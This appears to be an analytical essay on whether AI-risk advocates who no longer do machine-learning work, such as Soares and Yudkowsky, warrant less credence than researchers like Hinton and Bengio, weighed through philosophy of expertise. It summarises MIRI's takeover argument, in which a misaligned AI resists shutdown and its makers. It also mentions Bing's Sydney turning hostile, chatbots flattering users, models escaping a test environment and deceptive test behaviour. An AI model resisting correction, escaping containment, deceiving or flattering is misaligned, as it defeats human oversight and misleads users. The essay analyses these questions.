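# The credibility of AI risk advocates who no longer do technical machine-learning work

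## Who the advocates are and what is disputed

Several of the best-known people who want governments to halt advanced artificial intelligence (AI) do no technical research on it. Some used to, while others never worked in modern machine learning, which builds software by training it on data instead of writing its rules by hand. Scientists with long research records give related warnings, most notably Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped create deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses large neural networks and underlies today's AI. Researchers and lawmakers hear from both groups and have to decide whether a warning counts for less when it comes from someone who neither builds nor studies these systems.

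### The strong warning and the mild one

The warnings concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses humans at essentially every mental task, which nobody has built. The strong form of the warning is that a superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone, so governments must stop its development. This version comes mainly from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) predicts "an unprecedented catastrophe" if developers reach smarter-than-human AI this decade. It reports that MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction at "upward of 90%" without an aggressive policy response soon.

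Their argument runs roughly as follows. There is no obvious barrier to AI surpassing human ability. Transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, went from no knowledge of the game to beating any human within three days. An AI that could carry out long projects would have to keep pursuing its goals despite obstacles, much as a chess program replans after each of its opponent's moves. Developers cannot choose those goals precisely, because training shapes outward behaviour and nobody can yet determine what has formed inside the network. Staying switched on and controlling more resources make almost any goal easier to reach, so a system with the wrong goals would have reason to resist its makers. If it were also smarter than they are, they might not get another chance to correct the mistake.

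MIRI wants an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until scientists understand far more than they do now. If governments lack the political will for that, MIRI wants them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), MIRI staff compared several courses the world might take and judged that every one except the off switch and halt carried an unacceptable risk of catastrophe. MIRI does not want the halt to be permanent. Its leaders have written that it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never developed superintelligence.

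The mild form of the advocates' position is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories agreed that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists; the people who wrote the standard textbook on AI; a co-author of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning; and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Leaders from Meta did not sign. The organisers kept the text short on purpose. They explained in a preamble, which DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) quoted, that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks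 and that they hoped to open up discussion.

The sentence won broad support by being short, but it gives no probability, no account of how extinction would come about and no policy. Someone who puts the risk at 2% and wants better safety testing could sign it as readily as someone who puts it at 95% and wants the data centres closed. Hinton has given figures some way below MIRI's. He has called a 10% chance of extinction within twenty years a reasonable number to give governments, and in April 2024 he put the figure at more than 50%.

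Even so, MIRI uses the mild statement to support the strong one. *The Problem* quotes the 2023 statement directly after forecasting catastrophe, and later points out that the signatories included the three most cited living AI scientists. This is borrowed authority, in which an advocate supports a claim by citing better-credentialed people who share it, but here they share only part of it. Hinton and Bengio lend good support to the view that extinction is a serious possibility, but their signatures are not evidence about whether it is the expected outcome. A reader who moves quickly from one paragraph to the next could easily miss the difference.

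### How MIRI moved from research to advocacy

MIRI now campaigns about the dangers of AI, but it began with the opposite aim. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He later examined that assumption and decided it was wrong. Around 2003 MIRI turned to the problem now called alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend.

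For some years after that the institute put most of its effort into building communities of people interested in extinction risk and in better reasoning. From 2013 it concentrated on "agent foundations", theoretical work on what it means for a system to reason, decide and hold goals. In 2017 it shifted to a new line of alignment research with much more engineering in it, and by default it did not publish the results, for fear of helping others build dangerous AI sooner. (That choice still matters for how outsiders judge MIRI, since they cannot credit work they have not seen.)

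In December 2020 Nate Soares, then as now one of MIRI's leading figures, wrote that the programme MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He was not referring to the earlier theory, which some MIRI staff still count as a success. MIRI scaled back its research and spent about two years looking for a better plan without finding one.

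MIRI changed its strategy in 2023. Early in 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, explained publicly that policy and communication would probably take priority over research from then on. He gave two main reasons. The first was despair about technical work, because alignment research at MIRI and elsewhere was moving far too slowly, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more capable than some at MIRI had expected, which suggested that less time remained. The second was that members of the public and policymakers had taken the idea of extinction from AI more seriously than MIRI had expected. Bourgon thought such policy efforts were very unlikely to save humanity, but he considered every other plan he knew of even less likely to work.

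In explaining why the climate had changed, Bourgon singled out the public statements of Hinton and Bengio, which he said "seemed pivotal". So by MIRI's own account, advocacy became worth trying partly because two people with the record its leaders lack had spoken first. One MIRI staff member, who shared the institute's fear of AI, attached a dissent to the announcement, arguing that MIRI's long-run advantage lay in research. The dissenter thought technical argument, ideally grounded in experiments, was most lacking and was needed more than philosophical argument for the public. It would be addressed to government science advisers, regulators and decision-makers in the AI companies. Outside critics make a similar complaint.

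MIRI still supports a little alignment research. But in its 2026 budget forecast, it set aside about $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, and the research money also pays for most of the work on treaties and on monitoring computer chips. Soares and Yudkowsky now count as members of the communications team. Both think that humans should not attempt alignment at all at their present level of ability, and should first find ways to make people smarter. Leaving technical work was consistent with that belief, though it may not have helped their standing with technical people.

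### Five kinds of speaker

"Technical work" here means research or engineering on AI systems, or on the theory of aligning them, as opposed to policy, writing and campaigning. It includes MIRI's early mathematics. "Empirical output" is narrower and means published results from experiments on real AI systems, which many machine-learning researchers ask to see. A person's "research record" means all their published technical contributions, together with their standing among specialists. Using these terms, the prominent speakers can be divided into five groups.

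| Group | Example | Technical work in the past | Technical work now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never a machine-learning researcher | Eliezer Yudkowsky | Alignment theory | Not as a main occupation |
| Left technical work for advocacy | Nate Soares, Connor Leahy | Soares: software engineering and alignment theory. Leahy: building language models | Not as a main occupation |
| Eminent scientist, retired from regular research | Geoffrey Hinton | Neural networks, from the 1980s on | No |
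| Eminent scientist, still doing research | Yoshua Bengio | Deep learning | Yes |
| Recent laboratory insider who resigned | Jacob Coxon | Training large models at OpenAI and Anthropic | Left his post in September 2026 |

Yudkowsky is the clearest case of an outsider to the field. According to Transformer's *Book Review*, he first tried to build a general AI himself, came to think it might be deadly, and turned to safety research and warning others. None of this involved training neural networks. He and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book that presents the strong warning to a general audience.

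Soares and Leahy both moved from technical jobs to advocacy, but their backgrounds are otherwise mostly different. Soares left Google in 2014 to join MIRI, where he researched alignment theory, and is now its president, according to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. Leahy worked on building language models. In 2020 he co-founded EleutherAI, a group that aimed to replicate OpenAI's GPT-3 and release the result for free. In June 2021 it released GPT-J-6B, then the largest open model of its kind. He went on to run Conjecture, an alignment company, until 2026, when he wound it down and became US director of the campaign group ControlAI.

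Editors' labels do not help the public distinguish these career histories. Fortune calls Soares an "Ex–Google engineer" in its headline. Six weeks earlier, the editor of the news site Zeteo had introduced Soares's *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity* (2026) as the work of "an AI researcher". Both labels are defensible, but a reader who saw only the second might well picture someone who runs experiments on large models.

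Hinton's eminence is not in dispute. He received the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and in 2024 the Nobel Prize in physics. But he is open about no longer being an active researcher. When he left Google in 2023, aged 75, he described himself as "too old to do technical work" (*Hinton Leaves Google With Regrets*). In an interview published two years later, he described his mission as "not doing further research" but warning people about the risks of AI (Zhao, 2025, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover*). Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him and co-wrote the standard textbook on deep learning, has comparable standing and still does research.

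Coxon is another type of advocate, one with recent experience of how the most advanced models are made. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi reported that he spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage in making a language model. In September 2026 he resigned with a public warning that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence" (quoted in Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*). Few people outside the companies had heard of him before that week.

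The last column of the table shows that Hinton, like Soares, no longer does technical work. He retired from it three years before Leahy gave up running an alignment company. This is a common objection to Soares, but hardly anyone dismisses Hinton on that ground. People who find Hinton credible but not Soares must have another reason, most likely Hinton's work over the previous forty years. That may be a good reason, but it concerns his past record, so it needs a different defence from a complaint about recent output. A long record might be evidence of good judgement about neural networks in general, while recent output might be evidence of familiarity with this year's systems. Hinton has the long record, Coxon has the recent output, Bengio has a claim to both, and Yudkowsky has a claim to neither in machine learning.

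### Whether a discount exists, and whether it should

A credibility discount is the lower weight a listener gives a claim because of who makes it. Machine-learning researchers and lawmakers may apply one to advocates without a deep-learning record, and surveys, experiments, reviews and the conduct of hearings can help show whether they do. Surveys can't settle whether the discount is justified, because everyone could apply it and still be wrong to.

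Suppose a senator's aide receives a one-page memo reporting that AI models broke out of a company's test environment and gained access to other people's computers. The company's own account of the incident is attached. If Hinton signed the memo, the aide passes it on, but if Soares signed the identical page, the aide throws it away. The aide has discounted the claim because of who signed it. That discount is unjustified, because the claim rests on the attached account, which the aide could read in ten minutes, and the signature adds almost nothing to it.

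It can also go the other way. Say the aide asks both men whether some new training method would expose a model that was hiding its aims, and notes down the two replies as equally reliable. Now there is no discount, though perhaps there ought to be one, since the aide has no means of checking the answers and must rely on the judgement of whoever gives them. (Perhaps Hinton's reply should lose a little weight too, if the method is newer than his retirement.)

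Real cases are harder to interpret than the memo because the speakers seldom make the same claim. Hinton told Zhao that the safest path was to design superintelligent systems that care about people as a mother cares for her baby. According to Gioino, Soares said he could imagine favouring air strikes on Canadian data centres if they had a real chance of producing superintelligence. A lawmaker who responds well to Hinton and badly to Soares may have no view about their research records. Evidence that people give an advocate less credence because of his research record has to separate their reaction to him from their reaction to his claim, and much of what commentators offer as evidence does not do this.

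Listeners who cannot judge an argument directly can use the speaker's identity as a guide to the speaker's knowledge of current systems, contributions to the science, accuracy in earlier predictions, and personal stake in speaking out. These criteria favour different people. Coxon does well on knowledge of current systems, and Hinton and Bengio do well on scientific contributions. Yudkowsky, who has written about the subject for more than twenty years, probably has the longest record of predictions to check. A listener could be justified in discounting an advocate on one of these grounds but not on another.

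## What technical knowledge the warning needs and how fast it goes out of date

When advocates leave technical work, their knowledge of current systems is more directly at risk than any other reason to trust them. Hinton keeps his research record in retirement, but his knowledge of the best models of 2023, the year he left Google, becomes less useful each year. How much this matters depends on whether people can understand a field without working in it, and on which parts of the warning need that understanding.

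### Doing the work and understanding it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish between contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work and add to it, and interactional expertise, the ability to discuss the field competently with its specialists without being able to do the work. Someone with interactional expertise couldn't build an experiment but could follow the argument about whether to believe its result.

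Collins and Evans (2015) argue in *Expertise Revisited I* that people can acquire this understanding by talking with specialists for long enough, and that their technical judgements can then be as good as a practitioner's. Reading is probably a poor substitute, since on their account specialists' talk conveys much knowledge that nobody spells out. Their most ambitious claim is that no test using language alone could tell a fully immersed outsider from a practitioner, though they call this a bold conjecture and accept that it may be wrong.

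In *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics*, Collins (2016) tested whether he could pass as a gravitational-wave physicist when answering technical questions. He had been interviewing these physicists since 1972, and for about ten years from the mid-1990s he spent more time with them than with any other group, including other sociologists. But he could not do their calculations or help build their detectors. One of the physicists set seven technical questions, which Collins and another gravitational-wave physicist answered by email. Nine other gravitational-wave physicists then read both sets of answers without names, knowing that one set was Collins's, and had to say which. Seven could not tell, and the other two picked Collins as the real physicist.

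None of the nine got it right, a striking result even for such a small test. It shows that an outsider can reach this level, at least in written explanation, but not that outsiders usually do. Collins had spent a decade going to conferences and dinners. He and Evans are wary of people who claim the label without earning it, and they object to using it to let someone into a technical debate without separate evidence of the expertise.

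Nobody appears to have run such a test on Soares or Yudkowsky, though it would take little effort. A researcher at an AI company could write eight questions about how current models are trained and how they fail, and other researchers could mark the answers blind. The result would be better evidence of MIRI's grasp of the technology than most of the argument about credentials is.

In 2015 Collins repeated the exercise to find out how much he had forgotten. For three or four years he had gone to only about one physics meeting a year. The new test had eight new questions, and more people took it, including astronomers and astrophysicists from the same department as some of the specialists. Markers gave each answer one to four points, for a maximum of 32.

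| Who answered | Average score from four gravitational-wave physicists | Average score from two ordinary social scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Three gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 19 |
| Collins | 25 | 20 |
| Three astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 17 |
| Two social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 19 |

Collins still did far better than the physicists from neighbouring specialisms. But on a question about what problems a detector avoids by being underground, he was sure that he was right and the specialists were wrong. After many inquiries, he found that his answer had been correct ten years earlier. He was thinking of disturbances from wind and changing air density, but specialists had since concluded that tiny seismic ripples in the ground mattered more. He had no sign that his knowledge was out of date, so he was as certain as he would have been in 2005.

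Collins thought a short conversation would have repaired such gaps, but he found it much harder to recover his sense of whom to believe. When the first real signal arrived, 45 people wrote the emails he kept from the first two days, and he knew only 20 of them even roughly. He reckoned he would have known about 40 a few years earlier. Specialists constantly use this knowledge of each other. In 1996 Joseph Weber, who had lost his credibility over earlier claims to have detected gravitational waves, published a respectable-looking paper with a new claim. Collins found that he himself was the only person in the field who had read it.

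An advocate who leaves technical work probably loses two things at different speeds, knowledge of how training methods work and a sense of which new papers experts take seriously. Soares can ask a friend at a laboratory whether a training method still works as he remembers. It's harder to ask which of two hundred new papers experts have quietly decided to ignore.

The right-hand column of Collins's table suggests that the loss is hard to spot from outside. The ordinary social scientists gave everybody roughly the same score and ranked Collins slightly above the real specialists. A member of the public listening to two confident people discuss neural networks may be in much the same position.

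### Trespassing in both directions

Critics who say that MIRI's leaders are outside their field can draw on a philosophical argument. Ballantyne's *Epistemic Trespassing* (2018) is about experts who judge questions in a field where they lack competence. One of his examples is Linus Pauling, a great chemist who later insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Ballantyne defines an expert as someone who simultaneously has enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions and enough skill to interpret it. By this definition, people can stop being experts without forgetting anything if they don't keep up with new evidence.

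Yudkowsky looks like a trespasser when he judges what neural networks will do, since his own technical work was in alignment theory. Ballantyne considers three defences that someone in this position might offer: the other field has nothing relevant to add, the evidence from one's own field is already conclusive, or one's skills carry over. He thinks people can rarely justify any of them. He cites psychological experiments against the third. In one, people who could solve a puzzle about medicine failed to solve the same underlying problem when it was presented as a puzzle about warfare. Skill at proving theorems about ideal reasoners may likewise fail to carry over to real networks.

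The charge applies equally to engineers. Someone who has spent ten years training language models has excellent evidence about language models. If that person says a superintelligence would be easy to control, they are making a claim about a system no one has built, and their experience is relevant only to the extent that the system would resemble current ones. Ballantyne writes that a classical pianist who claims to be able to play bebop ought to sit down and play some. Neither engineers nor Yudkowsky can demonstrate their claims about superintelligence in this way.

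*Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, a reply to Ballantyne on the blog Noahpinion, objects that he never properly settles who gets to decide who is trespassing. In the AI risk debate, who counts as a trespasser depends on how the danger is understood. Soares is the trespasser if it is a question about neural networks, but the engineers are if it is a question about how goal-directed systems behave in general. Surveys have found that many engineers have not encountered the basic concepts of alignment theory.

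Ballantyne offers an answer of sorts in his idea of hybridized questions, which no single field can settle. Explaining the extinction that ended the Cretaceous, for example, takes palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. Whether AI will cause human extinction is surely a question of this type, so anyone who answers it alone is trespassing in at least one field outside their own. He advises such people to acquire the missing expertise, hold their answers less confidently, or work with people from the other fields.

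Lower confidence would seriously undermine MIRI's estimate of "upward of 90%" and any flat assurance that there is nothing to worry about. It would barely affect the one-sentence statement of 2023, which gives no probability.

Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, are more lenient. They think trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers allow, but that a justified trespasser must also have a good sense of how and to whom to defer, which means taking other people's opinions and the state of the debate very seriously. A listener without a computer science degree can check this by looking at how an advocate treats well-informed people who disagree. Yudkowsky and Soares do poorly on this test when they liken researchers who are hopeful about alignment to alchemists in their book, as does an engineer who dismisses the whole subject as science fiction.

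### Four claims inside the warning

Deciding which experts a question needs is itself a technical judgement, and experts sometimes get it wrong. After the Chernobyl accident, fallout contaminated sheep pastures in Cumbria, in northern England. Government scientists treated this as a problem about radioactive isotopes, soils and vegetation, and left out the farmers, who knew how sheep live on those hills. In *Expertise revisited II*, Collins, Evans and Weinel (2016) use the case to argue that how people formulate a problem determines whose knowledge seems relevant. The warning about superintelligence can likewise be mistaken for a single problem for machine-learning researchers. It contains at least four claims, and hands-on work teaches more about some of them than others.

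Hands-on work teaches most about how training shapes a model's goals. People who train models can change the data or the reward and see how behaviour changes, and they know which failures have remedies. Yudkowsky and Soares's book cites "Sydney", a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that raged at a journalist in 2023 after failing to break up his marriage, as an example of AI growing into an alien shape. In *More Was Possible*, a 2025 review of the book, Clara Collier replies that developers now have techniques that make such open hostility vanishingly rare, and complains that the book never mentions them. Someone who stopped following the technology in early 2023 would know about Sydney but not about these techniques.

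But behaviour can change without a change in goals. Soares argues in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* that modern AI engineers build enormous networks and train them on enormous amounts of data without needing to understand the minds they produce. He expects that the fastest way to build more powerful systems will continue to reveal little about how they work. If he is right, an engineer can be excellent at making models larger without having any special insight into their goals. The people with contributory expertise on this claim run experiments on how goals form or study the inside of trained networks, and they are a small part of the profession.

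**Whether those goals persist as capability grows.** Practitioners can compare small models with large ones and check whether a safety technique that worked on last year's model still works on this year's. They cannot compare a system too weak to overpower its makers with one strong enough to do it, which is the comparison that matters most to MIRI. The book argues that humanity gets only one try at that step. According to Collier, most people working on the problem expect future systems to have enough in common with present ones for experiments now to be useful. The disagreement is about how far evidence from present systems applies to systems strong enough to overpower their makers, which no experimenter has observed.

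In an essay that TYPE III AUDIO recorded for an alignment course, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt calls the two camps' approaches Engineering and Philosophy. The Engineering approach starts from existing or past systems and looks for problems that are already serious, or that are minor now but likely to get worse. A paper that measures how often a particular model cheats takes this approach. The Philosophy approach starts from the limit of very advanced systems and needs little technical detail. It allows thought experiments that would be implausible with today's technology, such as Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. MIRI's argument mostly takes this second approach.

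Steinhardt thinks empiricism and philosophy both have strengths for predicting AI. In a discussion of his essay *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different*, a commenter pointed out that all his evidence of sudden changes in AI came from the engineering side, and asked for any case in which philosophy had predicted better. Steinhardt replied that he didn't consider either approach inferior. He guessed that most people in machine learning would base their predictions on 95% empiricism and 5% philosophy, and said he would prefer something closer to half and half. That doesn't really provide the case the commenter asked for, and the half-and-half split is his judgement, not a measurement. Still, anyone who gives philosophy even a fifth of the weight he does is relying partly on reasoning that needs no recent experience with models.

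Experience with AI systems gives people some feel for how quickly abilities improve and what the improvement costs, but the rest of the claim about what a superintelligence could do depends on knowledge from other fields. In the scenario in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the AI makes tiny molecular machines as strong as diamond. A chemist would be a better judge of those than Hinton. People who secure power stations could partly answer whether an AI could take them over, and economists or soldiers might be able to judge whether rival AIs would hold it in check. Advocates have no special expertise in these fields, but deep-learning researchers don't have much either, so a listener who discounts Soares's view on this claim should discount a researcher's nearly as much.

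The book proposes that nobody should be allowed to own more than eight of the most powerful graphics chips of 2024 without international monitoring. When Collier reviewed the book, the largest training runs used tens of thousands of chips. Collier attributes the low limit partly to a belief that a shortage of hardware would hardly hold back an AI that could improve its own code. Whether eight is a sensible number therefore depends on how far better methods can replace chips, and someone who trains large models is far better placed to judge that than a campaigner. But that person probably knows nothing about whether China would sign the proposed treaty or how inspectors would find a hidden data centre.

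Part of this claim is a political judgment, which doesn't require expertise. Collins and colleagues separate the technical side of a public decision, which concerns what is true, from the political side, which concerns what people want and how much risk they will accept. People with a stake in the outcome have a say on the political side, and in a democracy that side takes priority. Politicians may reject expert advice, but Collins and colleagues hold that they must not misrepresent how strongly experts agree. Whether a 10% risk of extinction justifies giving up the benefits of superintelligence is a political question, on which Hinton and Soares have no more say than any other voter.

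### The argument from lapsed knowledge

The case for trusting advocates less once they have left technical work can now be set out in full.

1. Machine learning changes quickly.
2. People who do the work learn of the changes before other people do.
3. The warning depends on the things that change.
4. So people who have stopped doing the work are less reliable about the warning.

Machine learning changes quickly, but some parts of it change much faster than others. The method used to train a leading model can be obsolete within a year. But the basic idea of adjusting a network's connections a little at a time to reduce its errors was already in use in the 1980s, when Hinton was helping to develop it. Retirement does little harm to his understanding of why networks learn at all, but more to his knowledge of the latest method for training a model to refuse a request.

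Practitioners do generally hear first, but the argument assumes something further, which is that people who stop practising also stop hearing. Collins never practised gravitational-wave physics in the first place. What he lost by 2015 he lost by staying away from meetings, and Collins and Evans make the general point that interactional expertise decays or becomes distorted unless contact with practitioners keeps refreshing it. They offer this as an idea that still needs testing, and Collins's two-point shortfall in 2015 is at best mild support. (He thought the test understated his decline.)

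So whom Soares talks to, and how often, matters more than whether he still does research. MIRI is in Berkeley, close to several of the leading laboratories, and its staff could have the kind of conversations Collins had. But Collier describes MIRI as increasingly isolated even among people who worry about AI, many of whom it considers deluded. If that is accurate, it's a better reason to doubt MIRI's technical knowledge than anyone's job title. Likewise, nobody can tell how current Hinton's knowledge is from the date he retired. It would help to know whether his former students still discuss their results with him.

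### Whether the case depends on deep learning

The remaining premise is that the warning depends on the things that change. The best test of this premise is a dispute about the 2025 book. Collier, who also worries about superintelligence, argues that roughly the first two thirds of the book retell a story Yudkowsky worked out online mostly between 2005 and 2008, in which an AI improves itself at runaway speed, ends up with warped values, and kills everyone because people are in the way of its goals. In those years he was describing hand-coded programs and was sceptical of neural networks, which he has since admitted was a mistake. The technology turned out completely different from what he had imagined, but Collier points out that his conclusion stayed the same. The philosopher Will MacAskill has made a similar complaint.

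MIRI replies that its case never depended on a particular design of AI system. A system able to do the great things people want from superintelligence would have to be very good at getting its way in the real world, and only a tiny fraction of the possible systems with that ability would care about human beings. On this view, it makes little difference whether programmers write the system line by line or train it. MIRI's staff sometimes compare this to playing a strong chess program. Anyone can predict that the program will beat an amateur, even though nobody can predict its moves. By this analogy, Yudkowsky's guesses about neural networks were like guesses about the program's moves, and the warning doesn't depend on them.

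In Ballantyne's terms, this is the defence that the other field has nothing relevant to add. It would fully answer the argument from lapsed knowledge, because if no fact about deep learning bears on the conclusion, it doesn't matter that Soares and Yudkowsky are behind on the subject. But Ballantyne warns that this defence is easy to assert but hard to justify, because you have to know a good deal about a field to know that it is irrelevant.

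The chess comparison assumes that an AI would be an opponent, which is the point most in dispute. A chess program beats the amateur because its programmers gave it the aim of winning. An AI is an opponent only if it ends up with aims that conflict with human ones, which depends on how developers make it. The comparison is a good defence of the claim about what a superintelligence could do, but it gives hardly any support to the claim about how training shapes goals.

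Collier objects instead that the book departs from MIRI's own line. It devotes a chapter to the fact that developers grow modern AI systems through training instead of crafting them by hand, and uses this as evidence that the systems will have strange values. But Yudkowsky reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he expected people to craft them. He argued then that an AI's values would shift violently as it improved itself. If that is still the reason, Collier says, the chapter is irrelevant, because it should not matter how developers made the earlier, weaker system. Collier calls the book's thesis "selectively permeable to evidence".

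MIRI has a fair answer to part of this. Its staff say that alignment would be very hard even if engineers understood every component, and that training systems nobody understands makes it harder still. These claims are consistent. Suppose, to use invented figures, that Yudkowsky had thought in 2008 that catastrophe was 80% likely if people built superintelligence from components they understood and 95% likely if they trained it. He could have expected disaster either way and still have been right to treat the arrival of deep learning as bad news.

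But he would then have had to count other facts about deep learning as good news. Collier suggests several. Today's systems learn from an immense quantity of human writing, and may absorb human values and ways of thinking from it. When they do harm, the reasons are often easy to understand. For example, a chatbot flatters its users because flattery keeps them coming back, which is profitable. Progress has been fast but has followed fairly predictable trends, so people might get several chances to correct mistakes. Each of these points should lower the 95% a little, unless MIRI can explain why not. MIRI's staff say that the book's online supplement discusses the point about human writing at length. That is the right sort of reply, but it requires them to argue about how training actually works, and up-to-date technical knowledge helps a great deal with that.

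The two sides also disagree about how much of the argument depends on the speed of AI progress. Collier thinks that near-certain doom and the claim that humanity gets only one try both require a sudden leap from below human ability to far above it. Yudkowsky replied to an earlier version of the review that his arguments don't depend on such a leap. He seems to be right, at least logically, about the single try. However slowly AI improves, there will be a first system that could defeat its makers, and everything they know by then will come from systems that could not. Collier's argument is stronger on probability. Ten years of practice on systems with nearly human ability would surely improve the odds of surviving that first time, and a probability of doom above 90% is plausible only if the improvement would be small.

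The premise is therefore true of only some of what MIRI says. A person could have understood in 2008, and could still explain well today, that developers cannot yet read a system's goals directly and that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources. Soares's departure from research gives a listener no reason to trust these points less. But the high probability depends on recent facts, as do claims about current models' goals or which safety techniques have failed. An advocate who makes such claims without regular contact with the people doing the work deserves less trust than someone who has it.

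MIRI's reply also has a drawback. The less an argument depends on facts about real systems, the less any experiment can support it. If MIRI counts a new model's deceptive behavior in tests as confirmation, it cannot dismiss the next model's good behavior as irrelevant.

### Researchers outside the laboratories

If credibility depends on being close to the work, the argument from lapsed knowledge also weakens the standing of many active scientists. AI companies use their newest models internally before releasing them, and they publish less than they used to about how they make them. A professor who experiments on released models is a practitioner, but learns of some changes months after the staff of OpenAI or Anthropic. The argument also applies to Bengio, who does his research outside the companies.

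There is little direct evidence on how large the gap is in AI, but Collins's second test gives some idea of how large such gaps can be. It included astronomers and astrophysicists who worked in the same department as gravitational-wave physicists. The best of them had gone to the specialists' seminars for years, had read their papers while serving on review committees, and did related experimental work. As a group they still scored only 19, compared with 27 for the specialists and 17 for the social scientists. Collins took this as a sign of how specialised science is. A doctorate in machine learning may be equally weak evidence that its holder knows how this year's largest models behave.

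Company staff have the newest knowledge, but each has only part of it. Coxon, for instance, had worked on pretraining, which would have taught him how fast the models were improving but not necessarily how later stages of training affect the models' goals. Employees usually can't discuss unreleased systems in public, so outsiders tend to hear from them after they resign, when their knowledge has already started to go out of date.

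## What a deep-learning research record shows about who is right

Hinton's research record, unlike his knowledge of current models, does not go out of date. But it is a good reason to trust him more than Soares only if success in building neural networks makes someone a better judge of whether superintelligence would kill everyone. Philosophers have studied the general problem of how someone who cannot judge a technical dispute should choose between disagreeing experts.

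### How a layperson can choose between experts

In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a novice might use to judge rival experts: their arguments, the number of other experts on each side, specialists' appraisals of them (including degrees and jobs), their interests and biases, and their track records. Novices can rarely check the arguments directly, but they may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other answers none. Goldman treats this as a modest sign of superior knowledge and warns that a well-coached speaker can imitate it. To illustrate bias, he cites a study of cancer drugs in which 38% of reports funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. He thinks track records may be the best evidence. For example, only an astronomer can say now whether Santa Fe will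 have an eclipse on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check.

A deep-learning record reflects the judgment of other specialists, who award the prizes and cite the papers. By this measure Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, rank highest. They shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, also ranks very high, but for different work. He co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and most of his research concerns rational decision-making and reasoning under uncertainty. Soares and Yudkowsky rank far below all four.

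Goldman's other tests give a less clear ranking. Agreement among experts supports Hinton and Bengio if the claim is that extinction is a serious possibility, but it supports neither extreme. The median researcher in the largest survey put the chance of an outcome that bad at about 5%, far from both MIRI's figure and LeCun's dismissal. Interests count most obviously against LeCun, who has spent years in the AI industry, though advocates also earn their living by arguing their side. To judge performance in argument, a listener can at least watch Bengio and LeCun answer each other in a public debate held in Toronto in June 2023, where they took opposite sides. Track records could change the ranking again.

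Another philosopher, Elizabeth Anderson, gives more definite instructions. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that anyone with an ordinary education and web access can work out which scientists to trust about global warming. They can judge how expert and honest each speaker is and how responsibly each deals with criticism, then look for a consensus among those who pass.

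Anderson offers an eight-level scale for judging expertise. Laypeople are at the bottom, followed by people with a bachelor's degree in science, scientists with doctorates in other fields, outside scientists with a relevant skill (such as a statistician checking the statistics), and people with a doctorate in the field itself. The top three levels are active researchers, researchers whose findings others build on, and leaders who have won major prizes or opened up new lines of work.

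The ladder works well once someone has specified the relevant field. Global warming plainly belongs to climate science, but the danger from superintelligence could belong to deep learning or to alignment, and the ranking of the six speakers depends on which one is chosen.

| Speaker | If the field is deep learning | If the field is alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton | Top rung, though retired from research | Outsider with relevant skill |
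| Bengio | Top rung, still active | Active researcher |
| LeCun | Top rung, still active | Outsider with relevant skill |
| Russell | Outsider with relevant skill | Top rung |
| Soares | Second rung (bachelor's degree) | Published theorist without a doctorate, so no clear rung |
| Yudkowsky | Bottom rung (no degree) | Early theorist without a doctorate, so no clear rung |

Ranking everyone by their deep-learning record would oddly put Russell below LeCun on AI risk, which Russell has studied more. He has spent years on how to build machines that do what people want, and that work is closer to the subject than designing image-recognition networks is.

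MIRI has mixed results on Anderson's test of responsibility. She distrusts people who keep repeating a claim after someone has rebutted it. In her example, a denier of evolution says there are no fossils showing one species turning into another, a palaeontologist lists a series leading to modern whales, and the denier repeats the claim. A layperson needs no biology to see that the denier has not answered. Soares and Yudkowsky do answer objections, often at great length. But Anderson also distrusts researchers who avoid peer review or keep their methods to themselves for no good reason. Much of MIRI's case first appeared on blogs, and a layperson can't easily tell whether the institute had a good reason to keep its research private after 2017.

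Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgement where experts have reached no consensus, and they have reached none on extinction from AI. Her advice is less neutral here than it sounds, because a senator who suspends judgement on whether superintelligence would kill everyone is treating extinction as a real possibility, which is most of what the signatories of the 2023 statement asked for.

### The argument from record and the case of LeCun

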